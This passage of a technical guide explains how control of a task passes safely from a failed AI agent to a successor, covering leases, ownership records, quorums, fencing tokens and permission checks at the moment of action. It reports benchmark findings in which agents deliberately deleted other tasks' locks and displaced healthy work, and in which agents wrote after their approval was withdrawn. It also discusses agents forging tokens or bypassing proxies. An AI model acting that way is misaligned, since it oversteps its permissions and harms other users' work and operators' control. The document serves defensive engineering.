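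Khan and Khan treat a missed failure as worse than a false alarm, which makes sense for their system because a false alarm only gives the agent an unnecessary hint. The same choice would be reckless for the shop if a false alarm could lead to a second refund. It would be reasonable if the payment service refused A's requests once B was in charge, because a false alarm would then waste only some time and computing.

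A better detector would make takeovers faster and false alarms rarer, but would not make a takeover safe. Even if A has crashed, its last request may still be on its way to the payment service. Suspecting that A has failed is therefore enough reason to start a takeover, but the steps that follow have to work even if A is still running.

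## Leases and the appointment of one successor

Before B can take over the refund, A's right to act has to end, even if no message can reach A. Engineers usually ensure this with a *lease*, a grant of control that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. Exactly one successor also has to receive that right, even if several monitors suspect A at the same moment, so engineers keep a single record of who holds the lease.

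### How a lease works

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method for workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. In their example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a program. While the lease runs, the workstation can reuse its copy without checking that it is current, because the server will not change the program without the workstation's approval. To install a new version, the server has to wait until each leaseholder approves or its lease runs out. A workstation that crashes or loses its connection can therefore delay the change by at most 10 seconds.

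For an agent, the lease covers the right to act on a task. The *grantor*, which may be a monitor or a database, might give A a 30-second lease on the customer's order, and A might ask for a renewal every 10 seconds. If the requests stop, the grantor waits until the last lease has run out and can then lease the order to B without hearing from A. The method requires A to stop acting when its lease ends, without being told.

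Language models are poor at keeping time, so enforcing a lease is better left to an ordinary program. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes software for supercomputers that gives each agent its own supervisor. The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second. When the lease lapses, the supervisor freezes the agent and every program the agent has started, and it lets them continue if a new lease arrives.

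The renewals should not depend on the agent's main loop either. Fullscript, a health-care software company, renews the leases of its AI assistant from a separate timer so that the assistant does not lose its lease during a slow tool call. As with heartbeats from a separate thread, the timer keeps running when the agent is stuck, so the agent keeps its lease indefinitely. A monitor that detects the lack of progress therefore needs a way to block the next renewal.

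A short lease lets a successor start sooner, but it requires more messages and allows fewer of them to be lost. For the file use that Gray and Cheriton measured, a 10-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further. Fullscript uses a 15-second lease and renews it every 5 seconds, so the assistant can miss a renewal or two without losing control.

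### The timing rule

The grantor and A measure the lease on different clocks, so A has to stop slightly early. If no clock gains or loses more than a fraction *r* of the elapsed time, each clock counts between (1 − *r*)*t* and (1 + *r*)*t* seconds during *t* real seconds.

The grantor waits until its own clock has counted *D* seconds since it granted the lease. If that clock runs as fast as possible, the wait lasts only D/(1 + r) real seconds. A allows itself *H* seconds on its own clock. If that clock runs as slowly as possible, A continues for H/(1 − r) real seconds. A starts counting before it sends its request, and therefore before the grantor starts. A is thus certain to stop first if

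H/(1 − r) ≤ D/(1 + r), which means H ≤ D(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With D = 30 seconds and r = 0.001, A must stop after 30 × 0.999/1.001 ≈ 29.94 seconds. A clock with that error would drift by 86 seconds a day, but allowing for it shortens A's use of each lease by only 0.06 seconds.

The point from which A starts counting its lease matters more. If the grant took two seconds to reach A and A counted from its arrival, A would continue for almost two seconds after the grantor was free to appoint B. The same applies to every renewal. Metere's supervisors count from when they sent the heartbeat that earned the lease, then subtract a further margin.

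Gray and Cheriton point out that two parties can act at once if the grantor's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow. The opposite errors only make the holder stop sooner than necessary. The two clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as the grantor states the lease as a duration and both clocks run at nearly the right speed.

A's last action must also finish by 29.94 seconds into the lease. If a refund request takes up to 5 seconds to take effect, A must send it by 24.94 seconds. Only the time between A's last lease check and the refund taking effect matters. In Metere's experiments, agents sometimes waited up to 670 seconds for a reply from an overloaded model server, which is harmless because a model call changes nothing outside the agent. A can wait as long as it keeps renewing the lease, provided it checks the lease again before sending the refund.

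Some actions can take longer than the lease lasts. If a refund could take 90 seconds to go through, a 30-second lease would leave no safe moment to send it. A two-minute lease would leave about 29.8 seconds (119.76 − 90) in which to send it safely, but after a crash the customer would wait up to two minutes for a successor.

Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), part of a widely used system for running programs on many machines, expresses the clock rule as a ratio. By default, a candidate waits 15 seconds after it last saw the lease change, while the current leader steps down after failing to renew the lease for 10 seconds. These settings tolerate one clock running about 1.5 times as fast as another, which corresponds to r = 0.2. Working clocks differ by far less than that, so the leader can use most of the five-second gap to finish work it has already started.

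### Pauses and delays that break the rule

The rule depends on A's refund taking effect within 5 seconds of the last check. A pause in the program or a delay in the network can make it take longer.

If A checks its lease at 20 seconds and freezes before it sends the refund, the grantor appoints B at 30 seconds and B pays the customer. When A wakes at 80 seconds, it pays the customer again. Kleppmann reports that the database HBase used to have this problem. He lists possible causes of such a freeze, including a busy processor, a disk accessed over a network, and someone accidentally suspending the program.

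A 90-second network delay like the one at GitHub can cause the same damage even if A follows the rule exactly, because a refund that A sends at 20 seconds arrives at 110 seconds.

A separate supervisor solves part of the first problem, because if only the agent freezes, the supervisor can keep it frozen after the lease lapses. But if the whole machine freezes, the supervisor freezes too. When the machine wakes, an agent under Metere's design could run for up to a tenth of a second before the next check, long enough to send a request.

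An expired lease therefore lets the grantor reassign the work, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stresses that it does not show that the previous worker is dead. Where pauses and delays have a known limit, a long enough lease prevents A and B from acting at the same time. Where they have no known limit, the payment service also has to refuse requests that carry an old fencing token. The Kubernetes documentation warns that its method does not guarantee a single acting leader.

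### Choosing one successor

Suppose two monitors detect that A has gone silent, and one selects B as the successor while the other selects C. If each monitor told its candidate to start, the shop would have two successors and might issue two refunds.

The usual remedy is an *ownership record*, which lists the task, its current holder, the lease's expiry time and the *epoch*, a number that rises by at least one each time control changes hands. Monitors can change the record only by a *compare-and-set*, an operation that checks a condition and makes a change in one indivisible step. If A holds the order at epoch 7, the first monitor's request means "if the epoch is still 7 and the lease has expired, make B the holder at epoch 8". The second monitor sends the same request for C. The request that the database handles first succeeds. The other fails because the epoch is now 8, and its sender can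 read the new holder from the record.

Each monitor must check the record and change it in a single step. If these were separate steps, two monitors could both read epoch 7 before either wrote to the record, and each would then appoint its own candidate.

Fullscript uses such a record to make sure that only one server at a time runs a given conversation with its assistant. A single database statement covers four cases, which the table applies to A and B with Fullscript's 15-second lease.

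| Time | Request | Record before the request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | A claims the order | No record | A holds the order at epoch 1 until 12:00:15 |
| 12:00:05 | A renews | A's own lease, still running | The lease now runs until 12:00:20, and the epoch stays at 1 |
| 12:00:12 | B claims the order | A's lease, still running | Nothing changes, and B receives A's name |
| 12:00:21 | B claims the order again | A's lease, expired | B holds the order at epoch 2 until 12:00:36 |

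If A wakes at 12:00:25 and tries to claim the order, the claim fails, as B's did at 12:00:12, and the record does not change. Fullscript's code also handles a case that its list of four leaves out. A server whose lease has expired can reclaim it if no other server has claimed it, but the epoch still rises, so requests from before the gap carry a lower number than requests from after it.

The statement uses the database's clock, so the servers' clocks need not agree. A server that cannot reach the database refuses to run the conversation. If it cannot reach another server that holds the lease, it asks the database again who the owner is. Fullscript chose this rule because a lost connection does not show that the other server has stopped. In one test, the work continued on the other server for ten seconds after the calling server lost the connection.

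Many systems already keep a live list of which server is running what, but Fullscript warns against using it to appoint successors. A server that has just restarted begins with an empty list, and two servers that cannot reach each other may both treat the conversation as having no owner. The list is useful for finding the current owner, but only the ownership record is authoritative.

### Quorums

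The ownership record has to survive the failure of the agents it governs. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one durable database is enough for a modest number of agents. But while that database is down, nobody can renew a lease or appoint a successor. Restoring it from an old backup may also cause it to issue the same epoch twice.

Larger systems therefore keep the record on several machines and accept a change only when a *quorum*, a majority of those machines, has stored it. The agents do not count toward the quorum, so A and B can be the only two agents in the shop and still rely on a record kept by five other machines.

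Quorums work because any two majorities of the same group share at least one machine. With five machines, a majority is three, and two separate groups of three would need six. If three of the machines have recorded B as the holder at epoch 8, any three machines that could appoint C must include at least one of them, and that machine will reject any other holder for epoch 8.

The shared machine can refuse only if it has stored its vote. In the consensus algorithm Raft (2013), which keeps copies of a record in agreement, the machines use this principle to elect their own leader. Each machine casts only one vote per *term*, Raft's word for an epoch, and saves it to disk so that a restart cannot erase it. If a split vote produces no winner, the machines hold another election in a new term. They wait for random lengths of time before standing as candidates, so one usually wins before the others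 start.

Rutgers' *Raft distributed consensus* shows what can go wrong when machines act without a majority. Three of five machines fail, and the remaining two keep running. Later those two fail, and two of the first three come back. The returning machines have no record of what happened while they were down. If their last record showed A holding the order at epoch 7, they could appoint C at epoch 8, although the other two had already appointed B at epoch 8.

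Requiring a majority can also fail to prevent two clients from holding the same lock if one server's record of the lock expires too early. Kleppmann gives an example from Redlock, an algorithm that grants a lock when a majority of five servers agrees. One client obtains the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, which makes the lock expire early on that server, and a second client obtains it from servers 3, 4 and 5 while the first still holds it. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusion that the algorithm depends too heavily on timing.

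An ordinary majority is enough only if machines may crash but do not send false messages. The *coordinators* that grant leases in Metere's system must tolerate an attacker who controls some of them and makes them vote for two different changes. They therefore use larger quorums, so any two quorums share more machines, but fewer coordinators can be out of action before all changes stop.

| Voting machines | Majority | Crashes a majority can survive | Quorum in the supercomputer system | Crashes that quorum can survive |
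| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

### Split-brain and the two-machine case

*Split-brain* is a state in which each of two parties acts as if it alone were in control. It often begins when a network fault divides a system into two parts that both still work. Suppose the fault leaves A with two of the five voting machines and B with the other three, and both agents can still reach the payment service. The two machines on A's side cannot renew A's lease, because they are not a majority. A stops at most 29.94 seconds after it sent its last successful renewal request. The three machines on B's side can appoint B, but only once A's lease has run out.

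A safe handover needs both the quorum and the lease. Without the quorum, each side could appoint its own holder. The lease ends the right to act that A had before the fault. If A kept that right, appointing B would create the split-brain that the vote should have prevented.

Two machines cannot reliably appoint exactly one successor by themselves. If both must agree to every change, the failure of either one stops all appointments. If each may act alone when the other stops responding, a broken cable between them can leave two agents in control at once, because neither machine can tell whether the other has failed or only the connection has.

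The usual solution is to add a third voter. It need not run any agents and may store only the votes, but it should not depend on the same cable or power supply as the other two. A small organization whose two agents share an independent database may already have a third voter, because the agents can use the database to settle which of them has control.

A third machine helps only if two votes out of three are enough. One of Metere's test runs stopped completely when the system promoted a third coordinator before it was ready, because a group of three needed all three votes. The software now requires a candidate to prove it is running before it joins.

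### When the grantor or the monitor fails

Monitors, like agents, can crash or be cut off. If successors can be appointed only through the ownership record, the shop can run several monitors at once. A mistaken monitor may request a change too early, but the request will fail while A's lease is running.

Some systems still keep only one monitor active so that monitors don't work against each other. In Kubernetes' *KEP-4355*, a design for choosing leaders centrally, the component that appoints the leaders holds its own lease and must shut down when that lease expires. The chain of monitors watching monitors ends at the record, which a group of machines maintains by voting.

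A grantor that restarts after a crash has to honour the leases it granted earlier, even if it has lost the list. Gray and Cheriton have it store only the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after a restart, wait that long before allowing anything that could conflict with them. With 30-second leases, a restart delays new appointments by 30 seconds.

If the coordinators that grant leases stay down, healthy agents lose their leases and have to stop. Metere tested this with 16 agents that ran on a small language model and held 10-second leases from four coordinators. Renewing a lease required three coordinators, and he killed two. All 16 agents and the four simulations they were running paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later. They paused before ten seconds had passed because each lease was timed from a heartbeat sent before the failure.

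While all 16 agents were paused, none sent a new request to the model, but one request sent earlier still completed. It did no harm because it was only a request for text. A refund request that completed during the pause would have paid the customer. All 16 agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

The experiment is good evidence that a supervisor can enforce the end of a lease promptly. It did not test the timing rule under difficult conditions, because everything ran on a single computer, where the agents and coordinators shared a clock and an almost perfect connection, and no successor took over.

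When the coordinators that grant leases return from such an outage, every lease has expired, and a monitor that measured absence by clock time might replace all 16 healthy agents at once. Metere's system instead measures an agent's absence by the number of entries added to the coordinators' shared ledger. The ledger normally grows by one entry a second but stops when the coordinators do, so the outage does not count as absence.

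### When the successor fails too

B can fail in the same ways as A, so it needs its own lease. If that lease runs out, the same procedure appoints C at the next epoch. The payment service may then receive late requests from both A and B, but only C's requests will carry the highest epoch number.

Automatic replacement should have a limit, because the task itself may be making each agent fail. *HearthNet* (2026) describes a smart-home system that treats an agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. The system reissues the agent's unfinished tasks only if another working agent has the necessary abilities and the current rules allow a new lease. Otherwise, it tries again after increasingly long waits or passes the task to a person. An agent that returns with an expired lease has to fetch the current state and request a new lease.

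A new lease gives C permission to work on the refund, but C still has to find out whether A or B has already paid it.

### Who may displace a healthy agent

An agent with enough access to a computer can take a resource before another task's lease on it runs out. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that required something a healthy task already held, such as a network port, a lock or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and caused the other one to fail. The rate was 54.5% when the other task held a lease or lock. In one run, an agent found that another process had locked a code repository, so it deleted the lock and carried on.

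Most of this was deliberate. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. Adding a sentence that asked them to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful displacement only to 38.2%. Every case in the benchmark contains a conflict by design, so the results do not measure how often agents do this in ordinary use, but they show that a lease is weak protection if B can delete it. B should be able to request a change to the ownership record but not edit it directly.

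Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeaseGuard*, built a program that enforces this separation. It stands between an agent's choice of action and the action itself. Each protected resource has a lease that names the task and the user it belongs to, and includes a test of whether that task is healthy. When an agent proposes an action, LeaseGuard proceeds as follows:

1. It works out which resource the action would affect, even if the agent has used a different name for it.
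2. It looks up the lease and tests whether the current holder is still healthy.
3. It classifies the action as harmless, as one that would slow the holder down, or as destructive.
4. It allows harmless actions and limits those that would only slow the holder down. It blocks a destructive action against a healthy holder unless the agent has a signed, single-use permission for that action on that resource.

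If LeaseGuard blocks an action, it can offer the agent a safe alternative, such as a different port, or tell it to wait. The researchers compared it with four other arrangements in 60 conflict scenarios, using two small models with 0.6 billion and 2 billion parameters. The table combines the results for both models.

| Protection | Healthy task displaced | New task completed | New task completed and healthy task intact |
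| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to protect existing work | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Mutex | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

A *mutex*, a plain lock that makes agents take turns, worked no better than no protection. It controls when an agent may act but doesn't record who owns the resource, so an agent can still destroy someone else's work when its turn comes. The list of forbidden operations protected the existing tasks but blocked nearly everything the agents needed to do.

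LeaseGuard took less than 0.1 milliseconds on average to make a decision. The main delay came from the second model call that an agent needed to choose an alternative. These calls succeeded in 73 of 81 attempts.

The models in this experiment chose from a fixed set of actions, and every action went through LeaseGuard. A more capable agent with direct access to the command line could bypass it. The result therefore supports the rule LeaseGuard applies, but provides little evidence of how well the program would contain an agent that looked for another route. An early version of LeaseGuard accepted any agent that gave the current holder's task name. The researchers fixed this by checking the user's identity as well.

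The final version of LeaseGuard still allowed another agent to destroy a healthy task if the task missed a renewal and its lease expired. Zhu and colleagues suggest more reliable renewals, a grace period for tasks that still appear healthy, or a trusted supervisor that reports on them. These measures help only if the grantor can still obtain evidence about the task. If A is cut off completely, a rule that protected it until somebody proved it had failed could leave the customer's order stuck forever.

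A missed renewal is so harmful in LeaseGuard because the existing task is not required to stop when its lease expires. It keeps running without detecting that it has lost its protection. If A stops itself on time, a missed renewal wastes some of A's work and delays the refund, but nothing is destroyed.

A healthy agent can be replaced more gently. A can release its lease early, as Fullscript's servers do before a planned shutdown, so that B can start without waiting. A monitor can also refuse to renew the lease and let it run out. In Metere's system, removing an agent that is still renewing its lease requires an administrator's approval or a report of tampering signed by the agent's own hardware.

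Even an operator with full authority should not just replace A's name in the record, because A would continue to act until its next attempt to renew. For up to 30 seconds, both agents would be entitled to send the refund. Gray and Cheriton's rule for changing a leased file also applies here. The operator must first either get confirmation that A has stopped or wait for A's lease to expire.

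## Refusing the old agent's requests at the resource

A refund request that A sent before its lease expired may still be on its way. The payment service can refuse it if every request carries a *fencing token*, the epoch number under which its sender gained control.

### How a fencing token works

Suppose that A held the order at epoch 33 and B took over at epoch 34. Kleppmann uses these two numbers for clients that write to shared storage, and a refund works the same way:

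1. A gains control with token 33 and freezes before it sends the refund.
2. A's lease runs out, and B gains control with token 34.
3. B sends a refund with token 34. The payment service pays it and stores 34 as the highest token it has seen for this order.
4. A wakes and sends its own refund with token 33. The service compares 33 with 34 and refuses.

The service needs no clock and no information about whether A has failed. The method also helps if A has crashed, because the network may still deliver A's request after B's, as Hazelcast's *FencedLock* documentation points out.

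*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's programmers made existing file servers refuse writes from a program that had lost its lock. With each write, the program holding the lock sends a count of how many times the lock has been acquired, and the file server refuses any write whose count is lower than the current one. The database etcd comes with a small demonstration in which the user revokes the first client's lease, a second client writes, and the storage program then refuses the first client's late write.

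The tokens have to increase with every change of control. Redlock, the lock algorithm that Kleppmann criticises, gives each holder a random value, which distinguishes the holders but does not show which came later. The service also has to store a separate number for each order. Otherwise, once one order had reached epoch 34, the service would reject the first agent on every new order. Chubby's tokens include the name of the lock for this purpose.

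The service must accept a token equal to the stored one, because B may need to send several requests. A fencing token therefore does not prevent B from sending the same refund twice. Preventing duplicate refunds still requires an idempotency key.

An ordinary program, rather than the language model, should attach the token to an AI agent's requests. If the model could choose the number, A might copy B's token from a shared log, or send 99 and lock B out. This is a realistic concern because agents in ClashBench deleted locks that blocked them. If the grantor signed each token, the service could detect an invented one.

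### Why the guarantee holds

Let *m* be the highest token that the service has stored for the order. When a request arrives with token *t*, the service does one of two things in a single indivisible step:

- If *t* < *m*, it refuses the request.
- If *t* ≥ *m*, it sets *m* to *t* and carries out the request.

The value of *m* can never fall, because the service only replaces it with an equal or higher number. Once the service has accepted a request with token 34, *m* stays at 34 or higher, so the service refuses any later request with token 33. All of A's effects at this service therefore come before all of B's, however long the network delays a message or a program freezes.

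The proof assumes that the comparison and the effect happen in one step. If they are separate, A's request can pass the comparison while *m* is still 33, wait while the service pays B's refund, and then be paid too. The service also has to save *m* to disk, or a restart would erase it. Every request has to go through the comparison, since one unprotected route is enough to allow a second refund.

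### The AWS outage of October 2025

A separate, earlier check contributed to one of the largest cloud failures of recent years. Late on October 19, 2025, programs in Northern Virginia could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). InfoQ (2025) reported that the failure affected most AWS services in the region, the company's most popular.

The cause was in the records that translate DynamoDB's name into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program regularly produced a new plan for these records, and three independent workers applied the plans. Before starting on a plan, each worker checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

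One worker made this check and then fell far behind because it had to keep retrying its updates. Meanwhile, many newer plans appeared, and a second worker quickly applied one of them everywhere. The delayed worker then wrote its old plan over the newer one, relying on a check that had been correct when it was made but was now out of date.

At about the same moment, the second worker was deleting plans much older than the one it had just applied. One of these was the plan that the delayed worker had put into use, and deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. This left the records in a state that no worker could repair. The failure began at 11:48 p.m., and engineers had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but other services were affected until the following afternoon.

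The workers did use a lock. The AWS engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk that each update confirmed, in the same transaction, that the worker held the lock (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, automatic transcript). The delayed worker had failed to get the lock several times in a row. When it finally got the lock, it was allowed to write, but what it wrote was out of date.

The same could happen to B. It might hold a valid token 34 and send a refund it had prepared from an outdated customer file. A fencing token lets the resource check which agent may act, but not whether the action still makes sense.

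If the final transaction had also compared the plans' numbers, it would have rejected the old plan. But the designers wanted operators to be able to return to an earlier plan, and under a strict comparison operators would have to reissue that plan under a new number. AWS switched the automation off worldwide and, according to Howard, had deployed a fix in every region by October 28.

### Raise the fence, then read, then act

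Even with fencing, the resource still accepts the old agent's requests at the start of every handover. When the ownership record changes to epoch 34, the payment service still has 33 stored, and it keeps accepting A's requests until a request arrives with token 34. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* describes this case, in which the first client wakes and gets a request accepted after losing the lock.

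This does not break the guarantee, since A's effect still comes before any of B's. But B can still issue a duplicate refund if it checks the payment record before A's refund arrives. The service then accepts A's refund with token 33, followed by B's with token 34.

B can avoid this by contacting the service with token 34 before it reads anything. The safe order has three steps:

1. Raise the fence. B gets the payment service to store 34.
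2. Read the state. B looks up whether the customer has received a refund.
3. Act. B sends a refund with token 34 if there is none.

The service refuses any refund request from A that arrives after step 1. Any refund it accepts from A must therefore come before step 1, so B finds it in step 2. A cannot make B's reading out of date. The table shows how many refunds the customer receives, depending on when A's request arrives.

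| A's refund arrives | B reads, then sends | B raises the fence, reads, then sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before B reads | 1 | 1 |
| After B reads, before B's refund arrives | 2 | 1 |
| After B's refund arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

B has to read the current record, because a copy that lags by a few seconds might omit A's refund. The data B reads also has to include refunds that the service has accepted but not yet paid out.

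Some services have a command for raising the lowest token they accept. On others, B can raise it by using token 34 to make a harmless change, such as adding a note to the order, provided the service stores the token with every change.

A handover usually involves several services, each with its own stored number. If B raises the fence only at the payment service and refunds the customer, A can still ship a replacement through the warehouse. B should therefore raise the fence at every service A could use on this order, then read from all of them before acting. If the warehouse does not respond, B should delay the refund, because it cannot rule out a shipment.

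Apache BookKeeper's *The BookKeeper protocol* describes how a new writer takes over in a system that stores logs on several machines. The new writer first marks the old log as being in recovery and sends a fence message to the machines, which save it to disk. It then finds the last entry and closes the log. It may start writing to a new log only after these steps.

The new writer only has to fence enough machines to keep the old writer from getting the confirmations it needs. Suppose the system sends each entry to three machines and counts it as stored when two confirm it. Once the new writer has fenced two of the three, the old writer can get at most one confirmation, which is too few. In general, if each entry goes to *w* machines and needs *a* confirmations, the new writer has to fence *w* − *a* + 1 of them. The old writer can then get at most *a* − 1 confirmations, one fewer than it needs.

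A refusal from such a system does not prove that the request had no effect. The old writer's last entry may have reached one machine, and the new writer may find it there during recovery and copy it to the others. BookKeeper's documentation therefore advises treating a refusal like a timeout. If A's log ends with a refused request to such a system, B has to read the recovered record to see whether the request took effect.

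Fencing cuts off an agent even if it is healthy. BookKeeper therefore lets other programs read a log without fencing it, so that the current writer can continue. A monitor that only needs to check A's progress should likewise read without a new token.

### Why version checks are not enough

Many web services already offer something like fencing. A service can label each version of a record with an *ETag*, which changes whenever the record does. To update the record, a program sends the last ETag it received in an *If-Match* header, and the service makes the change only if that ETag is still current. This prevents the program from overwriting changes made since it last read the record.

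However, the check compares the state of the record, which a handover may not change. If B has taken over but has not yet changed the order, the label is still the same, so A's update passes.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested the same weakness with permissions. One service held the approval for changing a support ticket, and another held the ticket. When the approval was replaced but the ticket stayed the same, If-Match let the unauthorised change through in all 15 runs. These changes were stopped when the client checked both services again before writing. The extra check did not help in another 15 runs, where the approval disappeared between the check and the write.

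B could make a small change to the order so that A's label no longer matches, but A can reread the order, get the new label and retry, as a capable agent often will. A cannot get a new fencing token this way, because only the grantor issues them.

Version checks are still worth using alongside tokens. If a staff member edits the order after B has read it, B's token remains valid, and only the version check shows that B's information is out of date.

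### Checking permission at the moment of the effect

A fencing token settles whether the sender is still in charge. It doesn't settle whether anyone still wants this particular refund. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service checks the full case for an action in the same step that carries it out. The case has five parts, shown here for the refund:

- *A live grant.* Someone with the authority to do so has approved this exact refund and has not withdrawn the approval.
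- *Current premises.* The facts behind the approval still hold. For example, the order has not changed since.
- *Completed dependencies.* Any step that had to come first, such as a fraud check, is finished.
- *An exact match.* The request names the same customer, amount and operation as the approval.
- *An eligible path.* Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run that is sending the request.

A fencing token covers only part of the last item. All five parts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves the refund when the order is at version 7. The order changes to version 8, and the manager approves a refund for that version but then withdraws that approval. A program that checked each part separately might still pay, because the first approval is live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

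Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, sits in front of the service. It collects signed statements from the systems that hold the relevant facts and checks whether they make one complete case. The agent cannot write these statements itself. The service checks again as it makes the change, because an approval can disappear after CommitGate's check.

Current products often lack such a check. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product then did. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

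An agent that resumes after a pause is especially at risk of acting on authority it has lost. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves a tool call, then runs the call without checking whether anything has changed in the meantime. In the experiments, all 28 writes that had lost their authority during such a pause went through. With CommitGate's checks added, the system refused all 28 in the matching cases. A more careful model could not have prevented the unauthorized writes, because it had no turn between the change and the write.

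#### A test with coding agents

In another experiment, coding agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed four runs in each condition.

When the publishing service checked only that the code repository was at the expected version, it applied all 12 changes whose permission had been revoked. When it also checked the permission in the same step, it applied none of them, and it still accepted all 12 changes in runs where the permission was still valid. All the published code passed its tests, so test results alone would not have revealed the problem.

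The difference between the two services follows directly from their rules, so the models' behavior is more informative. None of them checked the status of the approval before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to a separate test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions named the test system as the fallback, and it had its own approval. Two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence.

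#### Telling the agent about the change

Another experiment tested whether a warning would make the check unnecessary. Agents worked through 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often the agents completed the task by making an unauthorised change when the service did not check for one.

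| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

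Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Without a notice or a status tool, the agents could still have discovered some of the changes by rereading the records, but they mostly went ahead anyway.

During a handover, a notice may not reach an agent that is frozen or cut off, or it may arrive too late. In 12 of the 15 cases where Qwen failed despite a notice, the model had issued the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. Telling A that B has replaced it is still worthwhile, but the service also has to check A's requests. The tasks were artificial and always contained a change, so the figures do not measure how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

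#### The cost of checking

CommitGate added little delay, averaging 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds on the first check. The complete process, including the approval and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is short compared with a typical model call. CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that. Its added time was measured against a simpler program that enforced the same rules, so it does not include the full delay of adding protection to a service that had none.

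The larger burden is setting it up, because someone has to list every fact an approval depends on. If the list omits one, the service may allow something it should refuse, and if it includes irrelevant facts, the service refuses valid work.

### Epochs that track authority

An agent's authority can also shrink while it stays in charge. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes an epoch number that rises whenever the agent's permitted actions or limits change. In one example, a trading agent places an order in a queue under epoch 41. The market then moves outside the conditions the agent was tested in, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to epoch 42. The program that takes orders from the queue rejects the old order, which needs a new authorisation before it can go ahead.

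In this scheme, the service compares each request with the current epoch and refuses any mismatch. With ordinary fencing, a service can compare a request only with the highest token it has received. Burrows describes both options for Chubby, where a server can check a token against the lock service's records or against the latest token it has received.

If the service looks up the current epoch in the ownership record, it can refuse A's requests before B has contacted it, which can shorten the gap at the start of a handover. The gap closes completely only if the epoch cannot change between the lookup and the moment the request takes effect. If the service loses contact with the ownership record, it must either refuse all requests or rely on the last epoch it read, which may be out of date.

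Shajari tested rejecting outdated orders only at a gateway on the same machine, in front of a simulated broker. The design depends on every order passing through the gateway and on a final step that prevents the epoch from changing midway, which the tests did not cover.

### When the resource cannot check tokens

Many services that agents use belong to other companies and have no field for a fencing token. The shop can put a *proxy* in front of such a service. This is a program that receives the agents' requests, checks their tokens and forwards only requests with valid tokens.

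The proxy protects the service only under *complete mediation*, meaning that no request can reach the service by another route. The proxy should therefore hold the only key to the shop's payment account. If A has its own copy, it can bypass the proxy. The proxy must also save the highest token to disk, and if the shop runs several copies of the proxy, they need to share one record of that token.

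A less obvious problem is that the proxy's check and the payment are separate steps. Suppose the proxy accepts A's refund with token 33 and forwards it, but the network delays it for 90 seconds. B raises the fence to 34, finds no refund in the payment record and sends one. A's refund then arrives at the payment service, which doesn't check tokens and pays it too.

To prevent this, the proxy must not confirm B's fence until it has the outcome of every request it has already forwarded for A. It can stop accepting new requests from A immediately and wait for the outstanding replies. If a reply never comes, the proxy should pass B a list of the unresolved requests. B cannot safely send the refund yet, but it can identify the request in doubt, which it could not do from A's last note.

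Another option is a *single-use grant*, a signed permission for one exact action that expires after a short time. The service must verify the grant and mark it as used in the same step as the payment, but it needs no information about which agent is in charge. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues the grant just before the action, and the grant specifies the action and the expected version of the record.

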